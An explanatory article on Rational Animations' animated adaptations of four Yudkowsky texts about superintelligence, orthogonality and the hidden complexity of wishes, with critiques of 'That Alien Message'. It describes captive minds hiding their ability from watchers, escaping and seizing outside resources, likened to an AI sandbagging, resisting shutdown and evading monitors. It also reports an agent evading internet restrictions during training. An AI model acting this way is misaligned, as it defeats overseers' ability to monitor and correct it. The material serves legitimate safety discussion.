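# Rational Animations' videos of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and stories on AI

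## The four texts and how the channel turned them into videos

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that makes narrated, animated films about artificial intelligence, clear reasoning and doing good. Four of its films adapt short texts that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 and 2008: "The Power of Intelligence", "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", "That Alien Message" and "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps". The texts, some essays and some stories, all express the worry that people may build machines far more capable than themselves before they know how to give those machines goals that are good for people.

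Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where he is a research fellow. He popularised the idea of "friendly" AI and writes on decision theory and ethics. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Its members still treat "the Sequences", a large body of his early essays, as their common reading. He wrote all four texts before the forum launched, about fifteen years before the chatbots through which most viewers first encountered AI. The texts are about powerful minds in general rather than any particular kind of machine.

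The channel's head writer posts only as "Writer". Writer (2021) explained in *Introducing Rational Animations* that the channel began in February 2021 as a project with Writer's girlfriend. They wanted to introduce a broader audience to rationality and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Writer wrote the scripts, narrated them at first, and did everything else except the animation and graphics. The YouTube account was older and still carried videos from Writer's adolescence, including one of a simple artificial neuron built in the game Minecraft. Most of the audience in 2021 came from those videos. Since March 2024 Rational Animations has also worked as a studio for hire, taking on anything from storyboards to whole productions.

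From the start, the channel planned to adapt essays. In the 2021 introduction, Writer asked forum members to suggest LessWrong articles and hoped to animate some of the best "historic" posts. Writer said the channel would credit and link to the authors whose texts it used, but would not urge viewers to join LessWrong, because a rush of newcomers could swamp the forum.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the orthogonality thesis

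Three ideas recur in the films. The first is the *superintelligence*, a mind much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning, scientific research, persuasion, engineering and calculation. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do only one thing.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people. It has two parts that can fail separately. The makers have to choose an objective that matches what they want, which is called *outer alignment*, and the system has to end up pursuing that objective.

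The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a mind pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", like the axes of a graph. If one axis is capability and the other is goals, a mind could sit at almost any point on the graph. Someone who rejects the thesis might hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly valuable and then pursue it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely a given AI is to have bad goals.

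### How far the films keep to the texts

The table lists the four works in the order in which the films appeared.

| Text | Written | Film released | Adapted by | Change to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" | August 2008 | By mid-June 2023 | No separate adapter | None; a word-for-word reading |
| "The Power of Intelligence" | 2007 | By mid-June 2023 | No separate adapter | None; a word-for-word reading |
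| "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" | 2007 | 27 September 2023 | Rational Animations, with Yudkowsky's approval | Slight changes in some places |
| "That Alien Message" | 2008 | 7 September 2024 | Arthur Frost; Yudkowsky reviewed the result | Substantial rewriting |

The last two dates are when Writer announced the films on LessWrong. The films are short. "The Power of Intelligence", for example, runs 7 minutes 20 seconds, according to the video index clip.africa.

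For the first two films, the channel used Yudkowsky's text as the script and added only a voice and pictures. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* suits this treatment because it is written as a chronicle, which a narrator can read aloud unchanged. It describes an imaginary people, the Pebblesorters, who care above all about heaping pebbles in "correct" numbers.

"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" was harder to read aloud because Yudkowsky had filled it with references to his other articles. Viewers cannot easily follow a link to an unfamiliar idea and come back, as blog readers can, so the channel changed the text in some places, mainly to deal with those references.

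Writer explained this caution in a note on another film, "The Parable of the Dagger", which the channel released on 29 July 2023. It adapts the opening piece of Yudkowsky's series *A Human's Guide to Words*, but is about logic and language, not AI. The narration follows the text almost word for word. Writer cut tags such as "replied" and "said", which are redundant when viewers can see who is speaking, but kept "cried the jester in horror", although the animation conveys much the same thing. Writer wanted to change the originals as little as possible and felt uneasy about having cut so many words already. Writer also wanted a leftover piece of written narration to show viewers that the film comes from something they can go and read. Writer was not sure afterwards that keeping the phrase had been right, and doubted that it mattered much.

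The dagger film also has one real addition, a short scene without narration at the end, because Writer found the story "way too sad without it". Writer decided against explaining the story's logic puzzle at greater length because viewers could follow the point without solving it, and suggested watching once straight through and then again with pauses. For the two word-for-word films on AI, the channel likewise left the narration alone and put its explanations in the comments and descriptions.

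"That Alien Message" departs from this practice. Frost's script has four numbered parts and a chatty narrator who twice says something foolish about the people in the story and then takes it back with "just kidding". The published version includes requests to the animators in square brackets. One is for stars that brighten and dim once a second while two people on a hill look at each other in confusion. Another is for a slow zoom out as a second line of code appears under the first, with only a few differences between them. Frost wrote for the screen from the beginning, whereas the animators of the earlier films had to find pictures for finished prose.

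Critics of the pebble film can attribute any sentence in it to Yudkowsky, because the words are his own. A sentence in the alien film may be Frost's, so a critic would need to check the 2008 story before attributing the wording to Yudkowsky, even though he reviewed the script.

### How the channel connects the films

The channel did not at first plan the four films as a set. In the summer of 2023, Writer said the team had until then chosen subjects using a large spreadsheet of guesses about each video's impact and popularity and, for outside texts, how easy they would be to adapt. Yudkowsky's stories may well have rated highly on the last measure, since they already had plots and needed little rewriting. Writer added that the team was now drafting documents to help it choose more deliberately and had a list of priority topics within AI safety, partly because some topics build on others.

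Even so, the channel had already joined the first two films into one argument in a comment pinned under "The Power of Intelligence". According to the comment, the pebble story is about the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a powerful AI will not necessarily share human values, and the second film is about how powerful and dangerous intelligence is. A mind that may be extremely powerful and may not share human values is a cause for concern, and in the channel's view the two films together make a very basic case for the importance of alignment.

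In the same comment, the channel drew a stronger conclusion: if humanity does not solve alignment, there is a high chance that it will not survive the creation of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The orthogonality thesis cannot support that estimate by itself, since "will not necessarily share" is much weaker than "will probably not share". The channel therefore added the premise that nobody knows how to reliably aim an AI at any goal. It used the well-known example of an AI built to maximise paperclips, which turns the Earth's resources into paperclips and kills humanity in the process. The channel thought even this scenario was too optimistic about human control, because a superintelligence created by a paperclip company tomorrow would probably not maximise paperclips either, and no one could predict what it would do. A viewer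 who accepts both films but thinks that engineers can aim AI systems fairly well has no reason to accept the high estimate.

The third film, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), moves from aiming an AI at a goal to choosing the goal. Rational Animations presented it as the start of a series on outer alignment, and promised later videos on how the problem affects present machine-learning systems and how it could lead to catastrophe. This framing comes from the channel more than from Yudkowsky's essay of the same name. The essay's central example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a stated outcome happen by altering probabilities, with no understanding of the user's wishes. In a note he later added to the essay, Yudkowsky stressed that the example is not literally about an AI, but wrote that its point bears on what a superintelligence would have to want. He therefore allows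 for the channel's use of the essay.

Rational Animations released *Specification gaming*, the first of the promised videos, on 1 December 2023, after films on global poverty and on uploading minds. It surveys real cases in which a machine-learning system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without producing the result its designers wanted. It also introduces related ideas such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task properly, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Viewers who watch the two films in order see the thought experiment first and then real cases, which answer the natural suspicion that only an imaginary device would behave like the Outcome Pump. In January 2025 the channel covered the other half of alignment with a film on goal misgeneralisation,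 in which a system learns an unintended goal during training and pursues it in new situations.

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) returns to the subject of the intelligence film, the advantage a superintelligence could have over its surroundings even under tight constraints. Frost never mentions AI in the script. The fast, clever minds in it are human, and viewers have to make the comparison with machines themselves or get it from the material around the film.

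### Contact with Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky became more involved in the films as the channel made larger changes to his texts. The first two films needed no new wording. He approved the edits to the wishes essay and then reviewed Frost's script.

In the autumn of 2023 the channel also tried to get new material from Yudkowsky. He and Writer had met at Manifest, a forecasting conference, and agreed that Yudkowsky would join the channel's private Discord server and write down his thoughts at whatever length he liked. The channel's writers would then condense them into something short enough to animate. Writer reported this in reply to MIRI's announcement of a new communications team, which was meant to find succinct ways to explain the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Writer offered to animate any short, polished text that MIRI produced, and invited its staff and every other AI safety organisation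 to the server. The head of the new team asked for an invitation and for a film to start with. Writer suggested "The Goddess of Everything Else", which is not by Yudkowsky, but also listed the wishes and intelligence films among a few favourites for their animation.

Around the same time, the person who runs readthesequences.com, a site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, asked whether to link each essay to its film. Writer saw no drawbacks, but warned that some films differ slightly from the texts and said that the LessWrong announcements record any changes. The channel had already pointed viewers to the site from the dagger film and the intelligence film, which let them find the essays without sending them straight to the forum that Writer wanted to protect.

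Writer has announced no further films of Yudkowsky's texts on AI since September 2024. "The King and the Golem", from November 2024, is a fable by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The 2025 films that Writer lists are mostly explainers, on subjects such as AI "sleeper agents", how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors, and how fast AI might automate mental work. The channel made one of them with the campaign group ControlAI. The channel was still releasing films in August 2026, when the statistics site OutlierKit published its *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. OutlierKit highlighted two recent successes, a film about what people know of one another's knowledge and another about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic.

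## Two videos on what greater intelligence can do

Both videos are about how much a mind can do when it thinks better than everything around it. "The Power of Intelligence" is Yudkowsky's essay on what human intelligence has already achieved. "That Alien Message" is his story about people who are cleverer and faster than their keepers but at first have almost no way to affect them.

### The argument of "The Power of Intelligence"

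Yudkowsky opens *The Power of Intelligence*, which MIRI publishes on its website, by describing the brain as three pounds of wet grey tissue that nobody would take for a weapon. He then describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had claws and prey had shells and venom. Each side kept evolving ways to counter the other's weapons, and no species won outright. An observer who judged by teeth and armour would have seen no threat in humans' ancestors, whom Yudkowsky calls the "Squishy Things".

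The observer argues that squishy bodies cannot produce the steel needed to cut stone or find blades lying about, that fingers are far too big to handle DNA, and that evolution is so slow that the Squishy Things could not fly between continents for at least another ten million years. All of this is true of what a body can do directly, but the observer overlooks that people can use crude tools to make better ones, much faster than evolution could change their bodies. Yudkowsky thinks people repeat this mistake when they doubt that an AI could do anything interesting over the internet until someone builds it a robot body.

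The rest of the essay is about why people underrate intelligence. They associate the word with book learning, or with a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. They object that success also takes charisma, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that an AI would have no money. Yudkowsky replies that charisma comes from the brain too, and that human minds invented both guns and money. The range of things intelligence can do also makes it hard to believe in. A promise to reach Mars sounds ambitious, but adding a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for ageing makes it sound wrong. Yet the same human ability, which scientists do not fully understand, has produced farming and aircraft and wiped out smallpox.

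The essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an AI without a body must be harmless. It is weaker as a forecast, because the Squishy Things had hands from the start and the step from human to superhuman intelligence may bring less new power than the step from ape to human did. The reply about charisma is also too simple, since not everything a brain does is intelligence in the same sense. A machine could be brilliant at mathematics but poor at persuasion, though it would then not be a superintelligence as defined earlier.

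Yudkowsky says little in the essay about what an AI would want. He calls intelligence dangerous only in the last few lines, and he mentions investors asking how MIRI would make money if it built a true AI. The channel's pinned comment turns the essay into a warning by adding that a superintelligence that people could not aim would be "an alien mind pursuing alien goals". Writer found the essay invigorating on first reading, but was later haunted by the thought of such a mind taking the planet apart.

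OpenAI's chief scientist has since used almost the same phrase. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive within his lifetime. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is weaker than the channel's claim that nobody can reliably aim an AI at any goal.

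### Brains or culture?

A different objection is that Yudkowsky credits the brain with what culture achieved. People had brains of roughly modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. A modern person alone in an unfamiliar wilderness, without tools or local knowledge, would probably starve. People reached the Moon by using techniques that millions of others had built up, tested and handed down. On this view, a single clever machine might achieve no more than a clever person stranded alone. Describing humans as "squishy" also understates their physical abilities, since they throw well and sweat so efficiently that hunters could run prey to exhaustion.

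The usual reply is that culture depends on brains that can absorb and extend it. Chimpanzees have lived on Earth as long as humans have, and even those raised in human homes do not learn engineering. An AI would also have access to human culture from the start. Today's language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and developers can copy whatever one system has learned into thousands of others without teaching each one separately.

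The reply seems right about where an AI would start, but it does not settle how fast the AI could progress. Much of culture grew through trial and error with real materials, and a mind that needs new experiments has to wait for them. Yudkowsky later treated the efficiency of human civilisation and the returns on evolutionary selection as separate topics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The main dispute about the alien story is also over how much a mind can learn without experiments.

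### The story of "That Alien Message"

Frost's script begins in a world like ours where people are "a fair bit smarter" and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night, stars begin to turn either much brighter or much dimmer, one star every 1.005 seconds, with the changes timed to reach Earth at that interval. People read the sequence as binary code. Within five hours they find groups of 32 bits, each made of four groups of eight, and notice that the sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 bits. They conclude that they are receiving a picture row by row, in four primary colours. In the comparison with AI, the people correspond to a system that finds the structure in raw data it receives without an explanation.

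The first picture, or "grid", ends after about a month and a half, and the next arrives ten years later. By then two theories have survived. One holds that the grid is a flat image of a five-dimensional space, and the other that it is the starting position of a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. The second grid rules out the automata. The third shows how movements speed up and slow down, which two grids could not, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists predicted. Some researchers look at only the first rows of a grid and predict the rest, to check that they have not merely fitted a theory to data they already knew. This stage represents a mind working out the laws of its makers' world from limited observations.

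After a thousand years and about a hundred frames, people understand that tentacled aliens, who seem rather dim, are trying to teach them the word "rock". People also conclude that their universe is a simulation on an alien computer, which the aliens could switch off. They decide to escape, and until then to hide how clever they are and how much they care about the simulation staying on. An AI in the same position would know that people were watching it and would perform below its real ability.

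Most of humanity then goes into frozen sleep while a small crew keeps working. When the aliens show the crew a rock, the crew says "rock", and the aliens are pleased. Within half an hour of alien time, the aliens connect the crew to their version of the internet. The crew learns the aliens' science, gets into their systems unnoticed, and has the aliens' laboratories build what it needs to act in the outside world. This last step is the story's answer to the earlier essay's question about an AI without a robot body. Such a mind can get others to do its physical work. Neither Frost nor Yudkowsky says what becomes of the aliens.

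### How much data and how much time

Each grid has 256 rows of 512 cells, with 32 bits in each cell:

256 × 512 × 32 = 4,194,304 bits.

At 1.005 seconds a bit, each grid takes about 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days. People work out the physics from four grids, which together hold 16.8 million bits, or about two megabytes, the size of an ordinary phone photo.

To explain how so little data could be enough, the narrator says that each bit "can at most halve your uncertainty". This is true on average but not of every single bit. Suppose that a bit answers a yes-or-no question, that each theory predicts a definite answer, and that the theories predicting "yes" have a combined probability of *p*. A "yes" eliminates the other theories, whose share is 1 − *p*, and a "no" eliminates a share of *p*. The average share eliminated is therefore

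*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half and reaches one half only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A lucky answer can do much better. If a detective has 1,000 equally likely suspects and asks whether number 7 did it, a "yes" clears 99.9% of them at once. But "yes" is so unlikely that the question eliminates only about 0.2% on average.

In principle, then, 16.8 million well-chosen bits could single out one possibility from a set whose size is a number about five million digits long. The grids carry much less information than that, because neighbouring cells are so alike. Even so, the amount of data is less of a problem for the story than whether the data have any bearing on what people want to know.

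The script's figures for time are largely consistent. A million years inside the simulation take 167 minutes outside, so the people live about 3.1 billion times faster than the aliens. With ten years between frames, a million years contain 100,000 frames, which is almost exactly the number in 167 minutes of footage at ten frames a second. One alien minute lasts about 6,000 years for the people inside, so half an hour of conversation gives them 180,000 years to prepare. The only figure that seems odd is the final wait of three alien days, which Frost's narrator calls "lifetimes" but which would last about 26 million years at the same rate.

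No AI has a speed advantage like this. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and computer chips run at a few billion cycles a second, which gives a ratio of about ten million. The ratio in the story is some 300 times larger. Even the ratio of chip speed to neuron speed is a poor measure of how fast a machine thinks, because a single thought may take a great many cycles. But the exaggeration makes it easy to see that if one side thinks much faster, a reaction that seems quick to the slower side can come very late for the faster one.

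### What changed between the story and the script

In the 2008 story that Rational Animations adapted, Yudkowsky pauses the narrative after the Seventh Grid, asks "My moral?" and spends several paragraphs on how much a mind can learn from data. Frost replaced this lecture with a short explanation that the old people in the story give to the young.

| | 2008 story | 2024 script |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Average IQ of 140, through gene selection | "A fair bit smarter" than us |
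| References to AI | Hardware melts whenever anyone tries to build a powerful AI; asides on superintelligence | None |
| Limit on learning | A bit "cannot be expected to" eliminate more than half of the probability | A bit can at most halve uncertainty |
| Reason for escaping | No stated reason | The aliens could switch off the simulation |
| Time inside and outside | Half a billion years in three days | A million years in 167 minutes, then three more days |
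| Speed ratio | About 61 billion | About 3.1 billion |

Yudkowsky's wording of the limit is the correct one, and he adds two qualifications that Frost leaves out. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He also compares his fictional scientists with Solomonoff induction to show how far they still are from the theoretical limit. This ideal method weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, favours the simpler ones and updates them all as data arrive, but no real computer could run it.

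Frost added the reason for escaping, which brings the story closer to the common argument that an AI may resist being shut down without fearing death, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it stays switched on. However, the people in the film are human, and viewers will naturally assume that they want to live. Showing whether an AI would behave the same way takes a separate argument, which the script can't include because it never mentions AI.

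Leaving AI out makes the film more dramatic, because viewers side with the captives and may notice only afterwards that they are the slow aliens in the comparison. It also leaves some viewers unsure of the subject. One early commenter on LessWrong could only assume that the film was about AI risk. Someone who wants to dispute its claims about AI first has to work out what they are.

### The falling apple

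Frost also cut the most disputed passage of the original. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though not necessarily as its leading theory. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

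titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered in April 2023 with a long essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* It grants that the first few images would teach such a mind a great deal, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and a webcam does not record what the mind would need to know about gravity. According to Newton, two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of around two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. titotal makes a slip in turning this force into an acceleration, which should be about ten times larger than the essay gives. The correction changes nothing important, because in ten seconds each apple would still move only about a billionth of a metre.

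The webcam shows apples falling side by side at the same rate, without approaching each other. Several explanations fit this, including that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a preference for simple theories counts against it. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from careful astronomy, including the shift in starlight during an eclipse, which Frost's script describes. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that both illustrations, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with software that included neither theory of gravity.

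Defenders of the passage replied on LessWrong that a mind with unlimited computing power could search through all short programs, and that a program for general relativity is quite short. Real photographs also contain far more detail than a single apple. Others pointed out that the mind would have to infer the camera, the planet and the apples as well as the law, and that many other short programs would fit the same few frames.

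titotal reads the passage as saying that the mind would give general relativity a fairly high probability, and the objection succeeds against that claim. Yudkowsky's words could also mean only that the theory is one of a very long list the mind is considering. This weaker claim is easier to believe and much less impressive, although a mind with the right theory already on its list would need less evidence later to pick it out. The film's version is more defensible than either reading, because its people have four decades and several detailed grids, and can test each theory against the next grid.

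### Attempts to decode such messages

In June 2022 a LessWrong member tried out the idea in a contest called "An Alien Message". Participants received a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA. They had two weeks to describe the process that produced it, ideally as a short program, and could work together. The file held 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, about as much data as eight rows of the first grid in the story.

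They solved it in two days. One participant recognised that the numbers were in a standard computer format for decimals. Others found local patterns, such as a number followed by its negative, and a member called harfe then worked out the whole rule. The program began with three numbers and kept adding to the list. It took the next two numbers, multiplied them and added 1, then recorded that result and the difference between the two numbers, subtracted each way. If either number was above 2 or below -2, the program halved the first one and moved on. A program harfe wrote reproduced the file exactly.

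The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but admitted that the puzzle had been too easy, because the numbers were in a human format and the file contained every step of the process. A real observer sees only a few measurements of a much larger system. Someone then posted *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, based on a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its creator said they would be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and no solution appears in the discussion below it. How hard it is to recover a short rule evidently depends on how much of its working shows in the output.

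Researchers who study possible messages from space have had similar successes with messages that someone designed to be readable. *The SETI Decrypt Challenge* (Heller, 2017) reports that a mock message drew more than 300 replies within a month. Sixty-six had the correct solutions, about half of them without help from online discussion. The story's first step, finding the shape of the grid, is also realistic. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method for finding the number and size of a message's dimensions from its bits alone. None of these exercises comes close to inferring the physics of another universe.

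### Is it a good analogy for AI?

When Rational Animations announced the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal called it a fun story and "a really bad analogy for AI risk". In the story, people have a whole universe to compute with and can run physical experiments in it. An AI has only the hardware people give it, and titotal argued that humanity would have more computing power until the AI had taken over part of the world. Taking over that part is a large part of the difficulty, and the story skips it by giving people thousands of years to do research. This seems to be titotal's strongest point, although an AI could do a lot of harm with less computing power than all of humanity has.

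The thousand-year guess that the aliens reproduce asexually drew more scorn. titotal wrote that nobody could deduce this from a video of five-dimensional creatures touching a rock, because too many kinds of biology would produce the same pictures. That is probably right, but the plot hardly depends on the guess. The captives succeed because the aliens talk to them and then connect them to a network, which lets them learn from the aliens' replies and research. A real AI would need less guesswork, because it would have learned from human writing from the beginning.

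titotal also objected that the people in the story are the first minds the aliens have ever dealt with. In reality, many weaker AI systems will come before any superintelligence, and some of them will misbehave in ways that put people on their guard. titotal imagined the aliens opening with a threat instead of a rock: the last people they contacted had interfered with their internet, and any new attempt would mean deletion. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Warnings help only if people can see them, however. Pachocki conceded, as The AI Downside reports, that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it, partly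 because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. The captives who hide their ability may therefore be a better guide to future AI than the aliens who never suspect them.

Two replies defended the film without denying that the comparison is loose. A forum member called mako yass wrote that no analogy is strong enough to reason from directly, and that people should instead rely on a general model they have tested against many stories. On this view, a story can help test the model even where it differs from reality. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the analogy is poor but thought the story was a "semi-reasonable intuition pump", meaning a thought experiment that makes a conclusion easier to grasp intuitively. His conclusion was that very superhuman AIs would threaten humanity's existence if they were misaligned and people had no other serious countermeasures.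 Close monitoring and lessons from earlier failures would count as countermeasures, so Greenblatt and titotal could agree about the film and still disagree about how well such measures would work.

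## Two videos on where goals come from and how hard they are to state

The other two films are about what a powerful mind or machine would aim at. In the pebble film, a people assumes that any clever mind would share its goal. In the wishes film, someone knows exactly what they want but cannot state it in a way that a powerful device can safely act on.

### The Pebblesorters and their unstated rule

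The channel announced its film of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* on 10 January 2023. The Pebblesorters in the story eat, mate and trade only so that they can build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They agree about small heaps, such as 23 or 29, but can't explain what makes a heap correct. Three thousand years before the story's present, a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and admirers copied it. Over the following centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. They eventually scattered every heap of that size, including Biko's original, made of 91 different gemstones.

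Yudkowsky never states the rule, but a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, meaning above 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. A heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 = 7 × 13. In the Great War of 1957, two countries fought with nuclear weapons over heaps of 1,957 pebbles, until a philosopher stopped the war by setting a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103. The narrator doesn't say why this persuaded anyone, but 19 × 103 = 1,957, so a heap of that size is incorrect. Someone who knew the rule could have settled the question by trying the first eight primes as divisors.

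One early reader didn't notice the primes until another commenter mentioned them. A second reader found it hard to believe that a people with computers had never spotted the pattern, and someone replied that readers would have missed a harder pattern too.

The Pebblesorters are about to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Sceptics called the Heap Relativists warn that such a system might decide to build heaps of 8, and would allow the project only if every computer had a bomb strapped to it. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd because they think a brain the size of a planet would surely see at once which heaps are correct. They believe that even if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would eventually have noticed the mistake and rewritten its goal to favour 101 or 103. Their nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 or 3 and sometimes an incorrect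 heap of 9, while fish build no heaps at all. The Pebblesorters conclude that smarter minds make smarter heaps, so they continue with the project.

Readers can see the mistake because they don't care about primes. All the evidence for the trend comes from Pebblesorters and their close relatives, who already want to build heaps. Intelligence helps them do it well, but the trend gives no information about a mind that wants something else. In a small illustration of the orthogonality thesis, Biko's AI would know at once that 91 is 7 × 13 and could predict exactly which heaps would horrify later Pebblesorters, but would keep building heaps of 91.

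Yudkowsky doesn't explain why the AI would not rewrite its goal. A machine that maximises heaps of 91 judges every plan, including any plan to change its own goal, by how many such heaps it would produce. If it expects to build a million of them with its present goal and none with a preference for 101, it will keep its present goal.

A commenter objected that a superintelligence would work out that the Pebblesorters mean primes, so a machine with the goal of making "correct" heaps would never make a heap of 8 or 1,957. That is true if the machine's goal refers to whatever its makers mean by "correct". But someone has to give it that goal, and Biko would have given it the goal of making heaps of 91 instead.

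### Would a rational mind give up an arbitrary goal?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man has made no factual mistake, but most people would call him irrational. If a preference can be irrational in this way, a mind that reasons far better than any person might notice that heaps of 91 are not worth pursuing and give them up.

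For this to work, some goals must be better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, an intelligent enough mind must be able to discover which, and that discovery must change the mind's goals. Someone can accept that such moral facts exist but doubt that learning them would change a machine's goals. MIRI illustrated this in a research agenda with an example from evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraception abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but feel no obligation to serve its purpose.

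A defender of the objection can answer that evolution has no authority over anyone, whereas moral truths give reasons to every rational being, and that a mind unmoved by those reasons would not be fully rational. But that makes it true by definition that fully rational minds are moved by moral truths. A machine that was not fully rational in this sense could still plan, invent and persuade better than any human, which is enough to make it dangerous.

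The objection leaves open the more modest possibility that an AI that has learned from human writing could abandon goals after thinking about them, as people sometimes do. Biko's machine has a single goal that a programmer wrote down exactly, whereas real systems acquire messier tendencies from training. The parable offers little guidance on how those tendencies would change as a system became more capable.

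Even an AI that discovered moral truths and acted on them might not be safe for people. An early commenter on the story suggested that AIs could arrive at a morality that required great consideration for other AIs and none for humans, similar to how many people think of animals.

### Are the Heap Relativists right?

Readers have disagreed since 2008 about whether the story supports moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. One thought it implied that the relativists are right, since there is obviously no right way to sort pebbles. Another concluded that anyone building an AI should avoid believing in an objective morality, because someone who did would trust the machine to find it. A third replied that even calling something "dangerous" expresses a preference, because nothing is objectively wrong with a heap of 8.

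91 was always 7 × 13, so the Pebblesorters who rejected heaps of 91 had moved closer to a standard they followed but could not state. This counts against the relativists' suggestion that opinions about 91 changed only with fashion. But the relativists are the only ones in the story who see that an AI could build heaps of 8.

Yudkowsky argued in other posts that August that a Pebblesorter who says "correct" and a human who says "right" are not disagreeing, because each word refers to a different standard. This is not relativism, because on his view 91 really is incorrect and torture really is wrong. But neither fact would motivate a mind that cares about something else. A moral realist can reasonably object that he biased the comparison by choosing a goal that readers find pointless, since suffering seems to matter in a way that prime numbers don't. But someone who rejects his account of morality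 can still accept his warning, which depends only on what the machine pursues.

Another commenter thought the analogy was strained because human morality must be far more complicated than "prime numbers = good". Yudkowsky had made much the same point about human values the year before, in the wishes essay. Once the Pebblesorters found their rule, a programmer could write it in a few lines, but people have no comparable rule to find.

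### The mother in the burning building

In the wishes essay that Rational Animations adapted, someone in a wheelchair uses an Outcome Pump to try to save their elderly mother, who is trapped in a burning building. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the user only experiences a history in which it did. Because the device doesn't take instructions in English, the user holds up a photograph of the mother, the device's scanners match it to her body, and the user sets the device to favour histories in which she is farther from the centre of the building.

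The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump makes any history in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them. This outcome also fits the settings, because the user never presses the button.

In its simplest form, the device does what mathematicians call conditioning. If it resets every history in which the wish fails and keeps all the others, the probability of any particular history becomes

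P(history | wish met) = P(history and wish met) / P(wish met).

The numerator is the ordinary chance that this history happens and meets the wish. The denominator is the combined ordinary chance of all histories that meet it. The table shows an invented example in which the wish is only that the mother be outside within ten minutes.

| What happens | Ordinary chance | With the pump | With explosions also ruled out |
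|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.6% | 60% | 0% |
| She falls from a window | 0.3% | 30% | 75% |
| A firefighter brings her out safely | 0.1% | 10% | 25% |

Without the pump, the mother has a 1% chance of being outside, so the pump makes each way of getting her out a hundred times as likely. It has no malice towards her or concern for her. An explosion is now the most likely result only because it was already the most likely way out. If staying inside would mean certain death, the pump raises her chance of survival from 0.1% to 10%.

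The user in Yudkowsky's essay makes matters worse by asking for distance instead of a yes-or-no result. The device handles such graded wishes by varying the chance of a reset. For example, if it resets 99% of the histories in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which the coin lands tails, the coin will land tails 99 times in 100.

Suppose, in another invented case, that every extra ten metres makes a history ten times more likely to escape a reset, and that a firefighter would leave the mother 30 metres from the centre while an explosion would throw her 60 metres. The extra 30 metres make the explosion a thousand times more likely to escape a reset than the rescue. Even if the rescue had been a hundred times more likely to begin with, the explosion would now be ten times more likely. The more strongly the device favours distance, the less the user can rely on disasters being rare.

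### Why adding clauses does not end the problem

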